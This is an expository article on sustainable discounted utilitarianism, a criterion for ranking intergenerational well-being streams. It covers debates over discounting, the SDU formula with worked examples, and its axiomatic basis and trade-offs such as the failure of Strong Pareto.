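# Sustainable discounted utilitarianism and related criteria that protect poorer future generations

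## Discounting future generations and the complaints against it

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) is a rule for ranking possible futures by how well off each generation would be. Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, proposed it as a correction to discounted utilitarianism (DU), the rule economists commonly apply to economic growth and to policies with long-term effects, such as climate policy. DU gives each generation less weight than the one before it. SDU does the same when the present is worse off than the future, but gives the present no weight when the present is better off. The case for SDU comes from a dispute about discounting that goes back to the 1920s.

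### Streams, utility and the discount factor

A well-being stream is an infinite list (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) of the well-being levels of generations 0, 1, 2 and so on. Economists often call x "consumption", but they mean it broadly. *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000) uses the word for everything that affects a generation's livelihood. A utility function U converts each level into utility, the quantity that a utilitarian adds up. Utility rises with x, but each further unit of x adds less than the last. For example, if U is the square root, raising x from 1 to 4 adds one unit of utility, and the larger increase from 4 to 9 also adds only one. A sum of utilities therefore already gives some weight to equality, because an extra unit of x adds more utility for a poor generation than for a rich one.

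The weight given to utility is multiplied by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, with each later period. For a discount rate ρ, δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 3% a year means a yearly factor of about 0.97. *"Future generations" are already here* (Crooked Timber blog, 2012) points out that, with 25 years between generations, a 3% rate values the lifetime welfare of parents twice as highly as that of their children and four times as highly as that of their grandchildren. Many of those children and grandchildren are alive now, so discounting gives unequal weight to the welfare of living people as well as favouring the living over the unborn. After ten generations, the weight falls to about 1/1,600.

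DU scores a whole stream by the formula

w = (1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ U(xₜ)

where the sum runs over all generations t = 0, 1, 2, … The factor (1 − δ) in front looks like decoration, since it never changes which of two streams scores higher. But without it, a stream that gives every generation a utility of 4 would score 8 at δ = 0.5 and 40 at δ = 0.9, and neither number bears any relation to how well anybody in the stream is doing. With it, the weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on add up to one. The score becomes a weighted average of utilities, and the constant stream scores exactly 4. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, call this scaling essential, because it puts one generation's utility and the welfare of a whole stream on the same scale. One can then ask whether a generation is better or worse off than the future that follows it, and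 SDU turns on the answer.

For example, when δ is 0.5, DU is indifferent between a stream that gives the first generation utility 1 and every later generation 4, and a stream that gives the first generation 4 and every later generation 1. The first generation carries half the total weight and all later generations together carry the other half, so both streams score 2.5. DU therefore sees no loss in making every later generation poor instead of prosperous if the first generation becomes prosperous instead of poor.

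### Richer, later, or never there at all

People have quite different reasons for counting future benefits at less than their face value. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, already warned against confusing the rate at which one discounts money with the rate at which one discounts utility. Economists now relate the two by a formula known as the Ramsey Rule:

discount rate on consumption = ρ + ηg

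Here g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, call ηg the wealth effect and ρ the rate of pure time preference. Suppose ρ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows at 2% a year. An extra pound a century from now then counts for about a seventh of a pound today, only because the people who get it will be about seven times richer. If consumption shrinks instead, ηg is negative and the later pound counts for more than a pound today. The dispute is mostly about ρ, which gives later people less weight even if they are no richer.

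Another reason to discount is that later people may never exist. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, yet he allowed that our effect on posterity, and even its existence, is less certain. Partha Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), explains that in a sum of expected utilities, the chance of extinction at each date works just like a discount rate. Asheim and Mitra set this reason aside by assuming that every generation will appear with certainty, which leaves only the question of fairness between people who will all live. That assumption must be dropped when a choice itself changes the odds of extinction, as the choice of how fast to develop AI may do.

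### The complaint against discounting

Ramsey refused to discount utility, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to weakness of imagination. He had not always thought so. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, reproduced in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he remarked that the cooling of the world was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) wrote of "our irrational discounting" and concluded that government, as trustee for the unborn, must defend exhaustible resources against reckless use. Nobody would give different weights to two otherwise identical members of the same generation, and Asheim and Buchholz see no compelling ethical reason why living at different times should change that.

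A second argument concerns outcomes. In an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, the path that DU ranks highest lets consumption fall towards zero, although society could have kept it constant for ever. As Asheim and Mitra stress, this happens for every discount factor below one, even when it is so close to one that each generation counts almost as much as the previous generation. Choosing a smaller ρ therefore does not avoid the problem.

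### The complaint against not discounting

Undiscounted utilitarianism gives every generation's utility the same weight. With infinitely many generations, total utility is usually infinite, so totals cannot be used to rank outcomes. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a ceiling on utility, which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it across generations. Later economists compared the running totals of two utility streams and preferred the stream whose total eventually stays ahead.

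The rule's demands on early generations are a more serious matter. Ramsey found that the rate of saving, multiplied by the utility of an extra pound spent, should equal the gap between Bliss and present utility. He credits John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation. If a society that saves £z a year saves one pound less, it delays its whole approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. The utility lost through the delay is the gap divided by z, and at the best rate of saving this loss equals the utility gained by spending the pound. Ramsey applied the rule to a family with £500 a year. In his illustrative table, Bliss is 8 units of utility, spending £200 yields 3, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60 of a unit. The gap of 5 therefore calls for saving about £300, or three-fifths of the family's income. Ramsey himself thought this "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally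 suggest".

The demand does not depend on his particular table. Dasgupta considers an economy in which investment always returns 5% a year and the best share of output to save is (0.05 − ρ)/(0.05η). He then inserts the values of ρ and η that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern had used in their work on climate change.

| Values from | ρ per year | η | Best share of output to save |
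|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

Dasgupta calls the 98% saving rate outlandish, especially as it holds however little capital the economy starts with. His model is extremely simple, with no technical progress or natural resources. But Asheim and Buchholz cite calculations by James Mirrlees and Sukhamoy Chakravarty, who used other growth models and still arrived at saving of around half of national income.

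Critics consider this plainly unjust to the people who come first. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Asheim and Buchholz quote, objected that utilitarianism may "demand heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for the sake of later ones who are far better off, and he reluctantly conceded that discounting could soften the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted that treating all generations alike is reasonable, but held that it conflicts with a strong intuition against excessive saving. The problem arises because, in the scaled formula for DU, the present generation's weight, 1 − δ, approaches zero as δ approaches one. Its loss is then outweighed by gains to an endless line of successors, even when, as Dietz and Asheim note, it is the poorest generation of all.

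Asheim and Buchholz defend equal weights by arguing that the fault may lie in the utility function. In their example there are two generations, and the second receives four units for each unit the first gives up. If U is the square root and δ is 0.5, the best split gives 1 to the first generation and 4 to the second. Without discounting, the best split is 0.4 and 6.4, which is the heavy sacrifice that Rawls complained of. But if U is the logarithm, whose returns diminish faster, the best split without discounting is again 1 and 4. They also prove that in three standard kinds of economy, any efficient stream that never declines is the undiscounted optimum for some choice of U.

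This answers the objection that equal weights must place an extreme burden on the first generation. But Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge that if a suitable U can justify almost any non-declining path, equal weights alone do little to determine which path is best. The choice then depends on how strongly one minds inequality between generations. In Dasgupta's economy without discounting, the best saving share is 1/η, so lowering it to 25% requires an η of 4, well above the values in the table.

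### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on social discounting and received usable answers from 197 of them in 2014. Zero was the most common recommendation for pure time preference, but the median was 0.5% a year, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. About 38% chose a value between 0 and 0.1%. The economists agreed much more on the overall rate for discounting the benefits of public projects. The median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable.

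Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, and many disliked the discounted utilitarian framework itself. In the working-paper version, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, 64% of the philosophers who answered set pure time preference at zero, as Ramsey did, compared with 25% of the economists. Yet the philosophers' mean overall rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists'. That average comes from only 11 philosophers, so the match may be partly due to chance. Nesje and colleagues attribute it to the philosophers' lower ρ and somewhat higher median η, which offset each other.

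The written comments matter more here than the averages. Both groups most often justified a positive ρ by the risk of extinction, which Asheim and Mitra leave out. Respondents also raised both of the old complaints, calling them "tyranny" (the weight on the far future shrinks to nothing) and the "hair shirt" (the present must make severe sacrifices for later generations). A survey can identify a rate that most experts will tolerate, but any single ρ is still open to one complaint or the other.

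### A rule that looks at who is poorer

The complaint against discounting seems strongest when later generations are poorer than the present, and the complaint against equal weighting seems strongest when they are richer. Dietz and Asheim build their case for SDU on this asymmetry. If the future will be richer, a further sacrifice today may raise the sum of utilities, but it also widens the gap between a poor present and a rich future, so there are grounds for a trade-off and for some limit on what the present owes. If the future will be poorer, a sacrifice today that lifts all later generations equally both raises the undiscounted sum and narrows the gap. A utilitarian and an egalitarian would both recommend it, and neither has a reason to discount the gains for arriving later. Asheim and Mitra wanted a criterion that requires the present to help its successors if they would otherwise be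 worse off, without placing a poor generation under an unlimited duty to save for rich ones.

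## How sustainable discounted utilitarianism scores a stream

Asheim and Mitra meet both demands by changing one step in the DU calculation. The DU score of a stream is a weighted average of the first generation's utility and the DU score of everything that follows:

w₀ = (1 − δ)U(x₀) + δw₁

Here w₁ is the DU score of the stream that starts with generation 1. It is in turn an average of U(x₁) and w₂, and so on. A very rich first generation therefore raises the DU score no matter how poor later generations are, and SDU removes this effect.

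### The formula

Let W₀ be the SDU score of the whole stream and W₁ the SDU score of the stream from generation 1 on. W₁ is the future welfare that generation 0 looks ahead to. SDU then has two cases:

W₀ = (1 − δ)U(x₀) + δW₁ if U(x₀) ≤ W₁

W₀ = W₁ if U(x₀) > W₁

The same rule gives W₁ from U(x₁) and W₂, and so on for every later date.

In both cases W₀ is the smaller of the two expressions on the right. An average of two numbers lies between them. If U(x₀) is below W₁, averaging it in pulls the result below W₁, so the average is the smaller expression. If U(x₀) is above W₁, the average is above W₁ too, and W₁ is the smaller. If they are equal, both expressions give the same number. The whole rule therefore fits on one line:

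W₀ = min{(1 − δ)U(x₀) + δW₁, W₁}

If δ is 0.5 and future welfare is 2, a present utility below 2 lowers the score. A utility of 0 gives a score of 1, and a utility of 1 gives 1.5. Any present utility of 2 or more, whether 5 or 500, gives a score of 2, because the score can never exceed future welfare.

Later generations affect W₀ only through W₁, and a higher W₁ always means a higher W₀. If its own utility is fixed, generation 0 therefore ranks the possible futures exactly as generation 1 will. This makes SDU time consistent, meaning that a plan that ranks highest at the start still ranks highest when a later generation reconsiders the rest of it. Asheim (2016) notes in *Sustainable growth* that SDU shares this property with DU.

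### Three streams, worked backwards

In the examples below, the numbers are utilities and δ is 0.5. Each score depends on the next one, so the calculation has to work backward. Finding a score to start from is easy when a stream settles at a constant level, because the score of a constant stream equals that level.

In the rising stream (1, 3, 5, 5, …), utility is 5 from generation 2 on, so W₂ = 5. Generation 1 has utility 3, which is less than W₂, so it counts, and W₁ is the average of 3 and 5, or 4. Generation 0 has utility 1, which is less than W₁, so W₀ is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5. DU takes the same averages, so it gives the same score.

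In the falling stream (5, 3, 1, 1, …), W₂ = 1. Generation 1 has 3, which is more than 1, so it gets no weight and W₁ = 1. Generation 0 has 5, so it gets no weight for the same reason and W₀ = 1. The DU value is 3.5 because DU gives weight to both rich generations.

In the stream (1, 5, 2, 2, …), generation 1 is richer than the generations after it. Since its 5 is more than W₂ = 2, generation 1 is ignored and W₁ = 2. Generation 0 has only 1, which is less than W₁, so it counts, and W₀ is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5. The DU score is 2.25.

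| Utilities | W₂ | W₁ | SDU score (W₀) | DU score (w₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, … | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1, 5, 2, 2, … | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

DU ranks the falling stream first and SDU ranks it last. SDU gives it the same score as a stream in which every generation, including the first two, has a utility of 1.

In the third stream, SDU shifts the rich generation's weight to the generations after it. DU gives half the weight to generation 0, a quarter to generation 1 and a quarter to all later generations combined. SDU gives half to generation 0, nothing to generation 1 and half to all later generations combined. Deleting the rich generation and applying DU to the remaining stream, (1, 2, 2, …), gives the same score of 1.5. Deleting a generation moves all its successors one place forward, so SDU discounts them once less than DU does.

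A generation with zero weight regains weight if it becomes worse off than its future. Raising generation 1's utility from 5 to 100, or lowering it to 2, leaves the SDU score at 1.5. Lowering it to 1 makes generation 1 worse off than its future, so W₁ drops to 1.5 and the score of the whole stream drops to 1.25.

### A comparison with the whole future

SDU gives present utility zero weight if and only if it "exceeds future welfare", as Dietz and Asheim write in the abstract of their working paper. Future welfare is the score of the whole stream that follows. In the abstract of the later published article, they write less exactly that the present gets zero weight when it "is better off than the future", which a reader could easily take to mean "better off than the next generation".

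The two readings give different results for the stream (2, 1, 5, 5, …). The first generation is better off than the second, but the dip lasts only one generation and lasting prosperity follows. Working backwards gives W₂ = 5 and W₁ = 3. The first generation's 2 is less than 3, so it keeps its full weight and W₀ = 2.5. Asheim and Mitra point out that in an economy whose technology changes over time, the stream that SDU ranks highest can contain such a dip.

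The opposite happens in (3, 5, 2, 2, …). The first generation is poorer than its children, yet it gets no weight, because the second generation's prosperity does not last and W₁ is only 2. This stream also shows why the comparison must use the SDU score of the future and not the DU score. The DU score of (5, 2, 2, …) is 3.5, which exceeds the first generation's 3 only because of the single rich generation. Under that measure, the first generation would count as worse off than the future, even though every later generation but one is poorer than it is.

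Comparing neighbouring generations would also make the score jump. In the stream (u, 1, 5, 5, …), the first generation would count if u = 1, giving a score of 2. If u were slightly above 1, that generation would be left out and the score would jump to 3. Under the actual rule, the score rises steadily from 2 to 3 as u goes from 1 to 3, then stays at 3.

### Three further requirements

The formula alone does not determine every score, because it only relates each score to the next. If utility is constant at 4, the scores 4, 4, 4, … satisfy the formula, but so do 5, 6, 8, 12, 20, …, where each score is the average of 4 and the next score. Every score in this second sequence depends on a higher one later, even though utility never rises above 4.

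Asheim and Mitra therefore add three requirements, all of which DU meets as well:

- A constant stream scores its constant utility.
- If every generation is at least as well off in one stream as in another, the first stream scores at least as high.
- The discounted score of the far future, δᵀW_T, goes to zero as the date T moves further away.

The requirement on constant streams is enough to exclude the series 5, 6, 8, … in this example. In a bounded stream, where well-being never exceeds some fixed ceiling, the requirements on constant streams and on better-off streams together keep every score between the utilities of the lowest and highest levels. Such a score multiplied by δᵀ approaches zero as T grows, so the condition on the far future holds automatically. The condition matters only when well-being grows without limit. Asheim and Mitra allow such growth as long as the discounted sum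 of well-being stays finite. With δ = 0.5, for example, well-being can grow at a constant rate for ever if it less than doubles each period.

### The backward calculation when a stream never settles

Many streams never reach a constant level from which to work back. For these, Asheim and Mitra choose a distant date T and use ordinary DU to score the stream from T onward. They then work back one generation at a time to generation 0, at each step taking the smaller of the average and the future score. The result depends on T, so they repeat the calculation with later and later dates. The SDU score is the number these results approach.

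If utilities alternate forever between 2 and 6, starting with 2, the DU score of the stream is 10/3, or about 3.33. With T = 2, the calculation starts from the DU score of the stream from generation 2 onward, which is also 3.33 because the pattern repeats. Stepping back over generation 1 leaves the score unchanged, because its utility of 6 is more than 3.33. Stepping back over generation 0, with a utility of 2, gives the average of 2 and 3.33, which is 2.67. Starting from T = 4 adds another pair of generations and gives 2.33, and T = 6 gives 2.17. Each additional pair halves the excess over 2, so the SDU score is exactly 2. The generations with 6 don't raise the score, because another generation with 2 always follows.

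The results also approach a limit for every other stream that Asheim and Mitra allow. Moving T one period later applies the SDU rule instead of the DU rule to one more generation. This can lower the score at that date but cannot raise it, and a lower score at one date never raises the score at an earlier one. Because the results therefore never rise as T grows, and cannot fall below the utility of zero well-being, they must approach a limit, so every stream gets a score. Asheim and Mitra then verify that these scores satisfy the formula and the three further requirements, which proves that an SDU welfare function exists.

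### What follows from the formula

The SDU score is never higher than the DU score, because at each step DU takes the average, while SDU takes the average or something smaller. This holds for every scoring rule that meets all the requirements. Suppose such a rule scored the rest of the stream 1 higher than DU does at some date. With δ = 0.5, at most half of the gap at one date carries over to the date before, so the gap would have to be at least 2 at the next date, then 4, then 8. The condition on the far future rules out a gap that keeps growing like this.

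SDU and DU give the same score to a stream that never falls. Every later generation is at least as well off as the present one, so present utility never exceeds future welfare, and SDU takes the same average as DU at every date. For steadily growing economies, everything people like or dislike about DU therefore also applies to SDU, including its dependence on δ. The scores can also be equal when a stream dips, as with (2, 1, 5, 5, …), which scores 2.5 under both rules. The scores differ only when some generation's utility exceeds its future welfare, which makes the SDU score lower than the DU score at that date and at every earlier one.

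SDU welfare never falls from one date to the next. W₀ is the smaller of W₁ and another number, so it cannot exceed W₁, and the same holds for each later pair of dates. Utility itself can still fall. In the falling stream, utility goes from 5 to 3 to 1, but the SDU score is 1 at every date because the score at the start already reflects the poverty to come. The DU score of the same stream falls from 3.5 to 2 and then to 1. Since SDU never exceeds DU at any date, today's SDU score also cannot exceed the DU score calculated from any later date onward.

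The last property is that, on bounded streams, the SDU score cannot exceed the limit inferior of utility, which is the lowest level that the stream keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. For the alternating stream this level is 2, and for a stream that settles it is the final level. Suppose the score did exceed it. Since SDU scores never fall over time, all later scores would also be above that level. But the stream keeps returning close to it, and each time a generation that is clearly worse off than its future lowers the score at its own date. The score at the next date must then be higher by at least some fixed amount. Because this happens endlessly, the scores would eventually pass any ceiling, which is impossible on a bounded stream.

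A permanent decline therefore limits the score no matter how late it comes. Suppose a hundred generations have a utility of 10 and everybody after them has 1. With δ = 0.5, the DU score is almost exactly 10, while the SDU score is 1. SDU is sensitive to the distant future here, as it was designed to be. But it would give the same score whether the prosperity lasted for one generation or a million.

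### Where the score is unique

For each bounded stream, the formula and the three further requirements allow only one score. Asheim and Mitra show that as the starting date moves into the distant future, the score of the remaining stream approaches the limit inferior. It cannot go above that level, as just shown. It cannot stay clearly below it either, because for any margin there is a date after which no generation's utility is below that level by more than the margin. If two rules met all the requirements but gave the same stream different scores, the gap between their scores would be at least as large at every later date, because stepping back in time never widens a gap. That is impossible, because both scores approach the same limit.

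The argument fails for some streams without a ceiling. Asheim and Mitra give the example (1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 8, 0, …) with δ = 0.5, in which rising peaks alternate with zeros. Two rules that satisfy all the requirements give this stream different scores. The backward calculation gives 1, because the utility at each peak exactly equals the welfare of the future after it, so every peak counts. The other rule starts the calculation from the limit inferior, which is 0, instead of from the DU score, so every peak drops out and the stream scores 0.

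Asheim and Mitra prove that the backward calculation always gives the highest score the requirements allow. In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim defines SDU by this calculation, which removes the ambiguity. Someone drawn to SDU because it protects poorer generations might still prefer the lower score, since every second generation in the stream has nothing. The choice does not affect streams that grow forever without falling, because every rule that meets the requirements agrees with DU on those streams.

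## The axioms behind the criterion and what it gives up

We can test a rule like SDU by applying it to particular economies or by asking which general principles lead to it. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that DU follows from a few conditions on rankings of infinite streams, most of them hard to reject. Many economists have read his result as the definitive case for discounting. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006) kept nearly all of his framework in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, published in its final form in 2012. They dropped one condition, added a principle of fairness to later generations, and arrived at a class of rules that includes SDU.

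### Koopmans' conditions

The framework starts from a ranking of bounded well-being streams. The conditions restrict the ranking, and a formula comes out at the end.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Any two streams are comparable, and the comparisons are consistent with each other. | If (3, 3, 3, …) is at least as good as (1, 4, 4, …), which is at least as good as (2, 2, 2, …), then the first is at least as good as the last. |
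| Restricted continuity | Tiny changes in well-being cause no sudden reversals, at least around streams that are constant from generation 1 on. | If (3, 2 + c, 2 + c, …) is at least as good as some stream B for every c above zero, then so is (3, 2, 2, …). |
| Monotonicity | A stream never gets worse when some generations gain and none loses. | (3, 2, 2, …) is not worse than (2, 2, 2, …). |
| Independent future | If two streams start at the same level, dropping the first generation from both leaves their order unchanged. | (7, 1, 4, 4, …) and (7, 2, 3, 3, …) rank in the same order as (1, 4, 4, …) and (2, 3, 3, …). |
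| Restricted dominance | A constant stream gets worse if its first generation loses. | (1, 2, 2, …) is worse than (2, 2, 2, …). |
| Independent present | If two streams differ only in generations 0 and 1, their order does not depend on what both have afterwards. | (1, 4, 5, 5, …) and (2, 2, 5, 5, …) rank in the same order as (1, 4, 2, 2, …) and (2, 2, 2, 2, …). |

Independent future combines two of Koopmans' postulates, including the one he called stationarity, and it makes time consistency possible. Some reasonable rules violate it, such as maximin, which ranks streams only by their worst-off generation. Maximin ranks a stream with every generation at 3 above one with every generation at 2, but it ranks the two streams as equally good if a generation at 1 is added to the start of both.

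The first five conditions are enough to give each stream a score, though not to determine the full formula. Monotonicity ranks each stream between a constant stream at its lowest level and one at its highest. Continuity ensures that some constant stream in between is equally good, and restricted dominance ensures that only one is. The level of that constant stream can therefore serve as the score.

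Independent future then simplifies the calculation. Suppose (3, 5, 5, …) is exactly as good as 4.2 for ever. Putting a generation at 1 in front of both streams cannot change this, so (1, 3, 5, 5, …) is exactly as good as (1, 4.2, 4.2, …). The score of any stream thus depends on only two numbers, the utility of generation 0 and the score of everything after it:

W₀ = V(U(x₀), W₁)

The function V is continuous, rises with W₁ and never falls when present utility, U(x₀), rises. If present utility equals W₁, V equals both. If present utility is below W₁, so is V, by restricted dominance. But if present utility is above W₁, the five conditions do not determine whether the excess raises V, or by how much.

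Under independent present, the criterion must be DU, with V equal to the weighted average (1 − δ)U(x₀) + δW₁, so a rich present always raises the score. Koopmans proved this using weak sensitivity rather than restricted dominance. Weak sensitivity requires only that the first generation's well-being makes a difference in at least one case.

### Hammond Equity for the Future

The alternative is Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF), a fairness condition that Asheim and Tungodden introduced. For any four levels x > y > v > z, HEF requires that the stream (x, z, z, …) is not strictly better than (y, v, v, …). Moving from the first stream to the second lowers generation 0 from x to y and raises every later generation from z to v, but generation 0 remains the best off.

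DU violates this condition. If the numbers are utilities and δ = 0.6, as it is throughout this section, DU gives (10, 1, 1, …) a score of 4.6 and (8, 2, 2, …) a score of 4.4. SDU gives them 1 and 2.

HEF takes its name from an older condition by the economist Peter Hammond. Under his condition, a loss to a richer person never makes things worse if a poorer person gains anything and the richer one stays ahead. It therefore allows taking 8 units from one generation to give 0.01 to a single poorer one. Egalitarians may accept that, but utilitarians cannot, because the total falls. HEF avoids this objection because infinitely many generations gain.

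Asheim and colleagues prove that HEF follows from more familiar principles. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, by which moving a fixed amount from a richer generation to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. To illustrate the proof, suppose generation 0 in the stream (10, 1, 1, …) gives 0.005 to each of the next 1,797 generations, one at a time. It ends up with 1.015 and they have 1.005 each, so every transfer satisfies the principle. Every generation is better off in (1.02, 1.01, 1.01, …) than after these transfers. By monotonicity and order, (1.02, 1.01, 1.01, …) is therefore at least as good as the original stream, as HEF requires. The same steps work for any four levels that HEF covers, because there are always enough later generations to share the transfers.

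Dietz and Asheim argued that such a sacrifice appeals to both egalitarians and undiscounted utilitarians, because it narrows the gap between generations and raises total utility. In the example, the present loses 8.98 and each later generation gains 0.01, so the total gain equals the loss after 898 generations. Measuring utility on a different scale would change the number of generations needed, but that number would always be finite.

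### From the conditions to a class of rules

HEF settles the question that the first five conditions left open. Suppose (10, 1, 1, …) were strictly better than (1, 1, 1, …). By continuity, it would still be strictly better if generation 0's level in the second stream rose by a small enough amount, say to 1.02. Under HEF, however, (10, 1, 1, …) is not strictly better than (1.02, 1 + c, 1 + c, …) for any c between 0 and 0.02. As c shrinks to zero, continuity implies that it is not strictly better than (1.02, 1, 1, …), which is a contradiction. The extra 9 units for generation 0 therefore do not make the stream strictly better. This argument uses only continuity and HEF, so it applies even to rankings that leave some streams incomparable.

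The main theorem of Asheim and colleagues is that a ranking satisfies order, restricted continuity, monotonicity, independent future, restricted dominance and HEF if and only if a welfare function of the form W₀ = V(U(x₀), W₁) represents it, where V equals W₁ whenever present utility is at least W₁. They call these functions sustainable recursive welfare functions and show that one exists for every suitable U and V. All of them also meet the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's two conditions, that neither the present alone nor the far future alone may determine the ranking.

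SDU is one member of this class. When the present is worse off than the future, SDU starts from W₁ and subtracts a fixed share, 1 − δ, of the gap between W₁ and present utility. The axioms also allow the share to vary with the gap. For a gap of size d, another rule in the class could subtract the share d/(1 + d), which is half of a gap of 1 and three-quarters of a gap of 3. That rule would give a poor present more weight the further it is behind the future.

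Asheim and Mitra chose SDU from the class because it is tractable and easy to compare with DU. Asheim later wrote that their paper includes an axiomatisation of SDU, but the appendix only verifies that SDU satisfies the axioms of the wider class. A footnote in the paper with Tungodden comes closer to singling SDU out, noting that it satisfies independent present when none of the streams being compared ever declines. This restricted form of independent present is a natural candidate for an extra axiom, but the paper contains no proof that SDU is the only member of the class to satisfy it. The axioms therefore support giving no weight to a present that is better off than the future, but not any particular δ, or even a weight that stays the same however poor a worse-off present is.

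### Why independent present has to go

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden argue against the independent present condition with the two pairs of streams from the table above. In each pair, generations 0 and 1 get either 1 and 4, or 2 each. If everyone afterwards has 5, generations 0 and 1 are the two poorest under either option. If everyone afterwards has 2, generation 1 is the best off when it has 4. They suggest that one can reasonably choose 1 and 4 in the first case and 2 each in the second. They also quote the economist Geoffrey Heal, who called the condition "surely not innocent".

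SDU's scores follow this pattern, with 3.16 for (1, 4, 5, 5, …) and 3.08 for (2, 2, 5, 5, …), but 1.6 for (1, 4, 2, 2, …) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, 2, …). In (1, 4, 2, 2, …), SDU gives generation 1 no weight because its successors are poorer. DU gives the same scores as SDU in the first pair, and 2.08 and 2 in the second. It puts the unequal option ahead by 0.08 both times because the common future adds the same amount to both scores in a pair.

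Supporters of independent present can reasonably reply that the level of unaffected generations should not matter, because the choice affects only generations 0 and 1, and their gains and losses are identical in the two cases. Under SDU, unaffected earlier generations already make no difference, because independent future rules that out, so supporters of SDU need a reason to treat later generations differently. They can appeal to HEF, under which what a generation owes its successors depends on whether it is better off than they are, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts HEF.

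The formal conflict can be proved without relying on intuitions about the two pairs. Weak sensitivity and monotonicity together guarantee a case in which a stream is strictly better if the present generation has x instead of a lower level y. Independent future permits adding the same generation in front of both streams, independent present permits replacing their common future with any other, and independent future permits removing the added generation again. So x must be strictly better than y for the present generation whatever the common future is. In particular, (x, y, y, …) must be strictly better than (y, y, y, …). HEF and continuity rule this out, as the argument about (10, 1, 1, …) showed.

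Asheim and colleagues also show that all six conditions in this result are necessary. If any one is dropped, some ranking satisfies the other five:

| Condition dropped | A ranking that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Independent present | SDU |
| HEF | DU |
| Restricted continuity | Undiscounted utilitarianism, extended so that it compares every pair of streams |
| Independent future | By the poorer of generations 0 and 1 |
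| Weak sensitivity | By the limit inferior of well-being |
| Monotonicity | By the limit inferior minus the well-being of generation 0 |

Only the first three are serious proposals, so anyone who adopts this framework has to give up independent present, HEF or continuity.

### The failure of Strong Pareto

Strong Pareto is the principle that a stream is strictly better if some generation gains and none loses. SDU violates it, since (10, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) both score 1. When the present is better off than the future, SDU ranks accepting and rejecting a benefit equally if it would reach only the present and harm no one.

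Any criterion that satisfies continuity and HEF violates Strong Pareto, whatever its formula, because it can never rank a stream (x, z, z, …) strictly above (z, z, z, …) for any x > z. Since HEF is weak compared with other equity conditions, Asheim and Tungodden investigated whether it was easier to reconcile with Paretian principles, and found that it was not. However, Asheim notes that SDU satisfies Strong Pareto among streams that never decline, where it agrees with DU.

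One could try to repair SDU by using DU to break its ties. This ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, HEF and independent future, but not continuity. It places (10, 1, 1, …) above (1.02, 1, 1, …), yet below (1.02, 1 + c, 1 + c, …) for every positive c. No numerical score could represent the ranking, because each level z below 10 would need a separate gap on the number line between the scores of (z, z, z, …) and (10, z, z, …), and the line cannot hold uncountably many non-overlapping gaps.

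Asheim and colleagues insist that continuity has ethical content. Combined with a strong enough efficiency condition, it rules out HEF and so removes this protection for later generations. HEF, Strong Pareto and even independent present are compatible if continuity is dropped. Dropping continuity offers much less freedom if each stream must still receive a numerical score. Alcantud (2013), in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, reports a "virtually universal incompatibility" between that approach and equity principles that judge streams by their outcomes.

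A later paper, *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020), gives another reason for abandoning Strong Pareto, one that does not involve HEF. It considers any welfare function that satisfies continuity, Strong Pareto and stationarity, which is the paper's name for independent future. Well-being runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the early generations have one level of well-being in the first stream and a higher level in the second, say 0.4 and 0.6. If there are enough of these early generations, the second stream ranks higher even if everyone who comes later has 1 in the first stream and 0 in the second. Under DU with δ = 0.6 and utility equal to well-being, four early generations are enough.

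The same holds for all pairs of streams that settle towards some level, so a finite number of early generations always decides their ranking. SDU avoids this result because it satisfies only restricted dominance, not Strong Pareto. The three economists also looked for a rule that would keep Strong Pareto and give up continuity, but could not construct one they considered attractive.

A second theorem in their paper shows that no welfare function can satisfy equal treatment, stationarity, restricted dominance and a very weak form of continuity together. Equal treatment requires that a stream stay equally good when generations swap places. SDU satisfies the other three conditions, so it cannot treat generations equally. For example, it scores (1, 3, 5, 5, …) at 2.92 and (3, 1, 5, 5, …) at 3.24, although only the first two generations have swapped places. Rank-discounted utilitarianism (RDU)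 keeps equal treatment but gives up stationarity for streams that decline.

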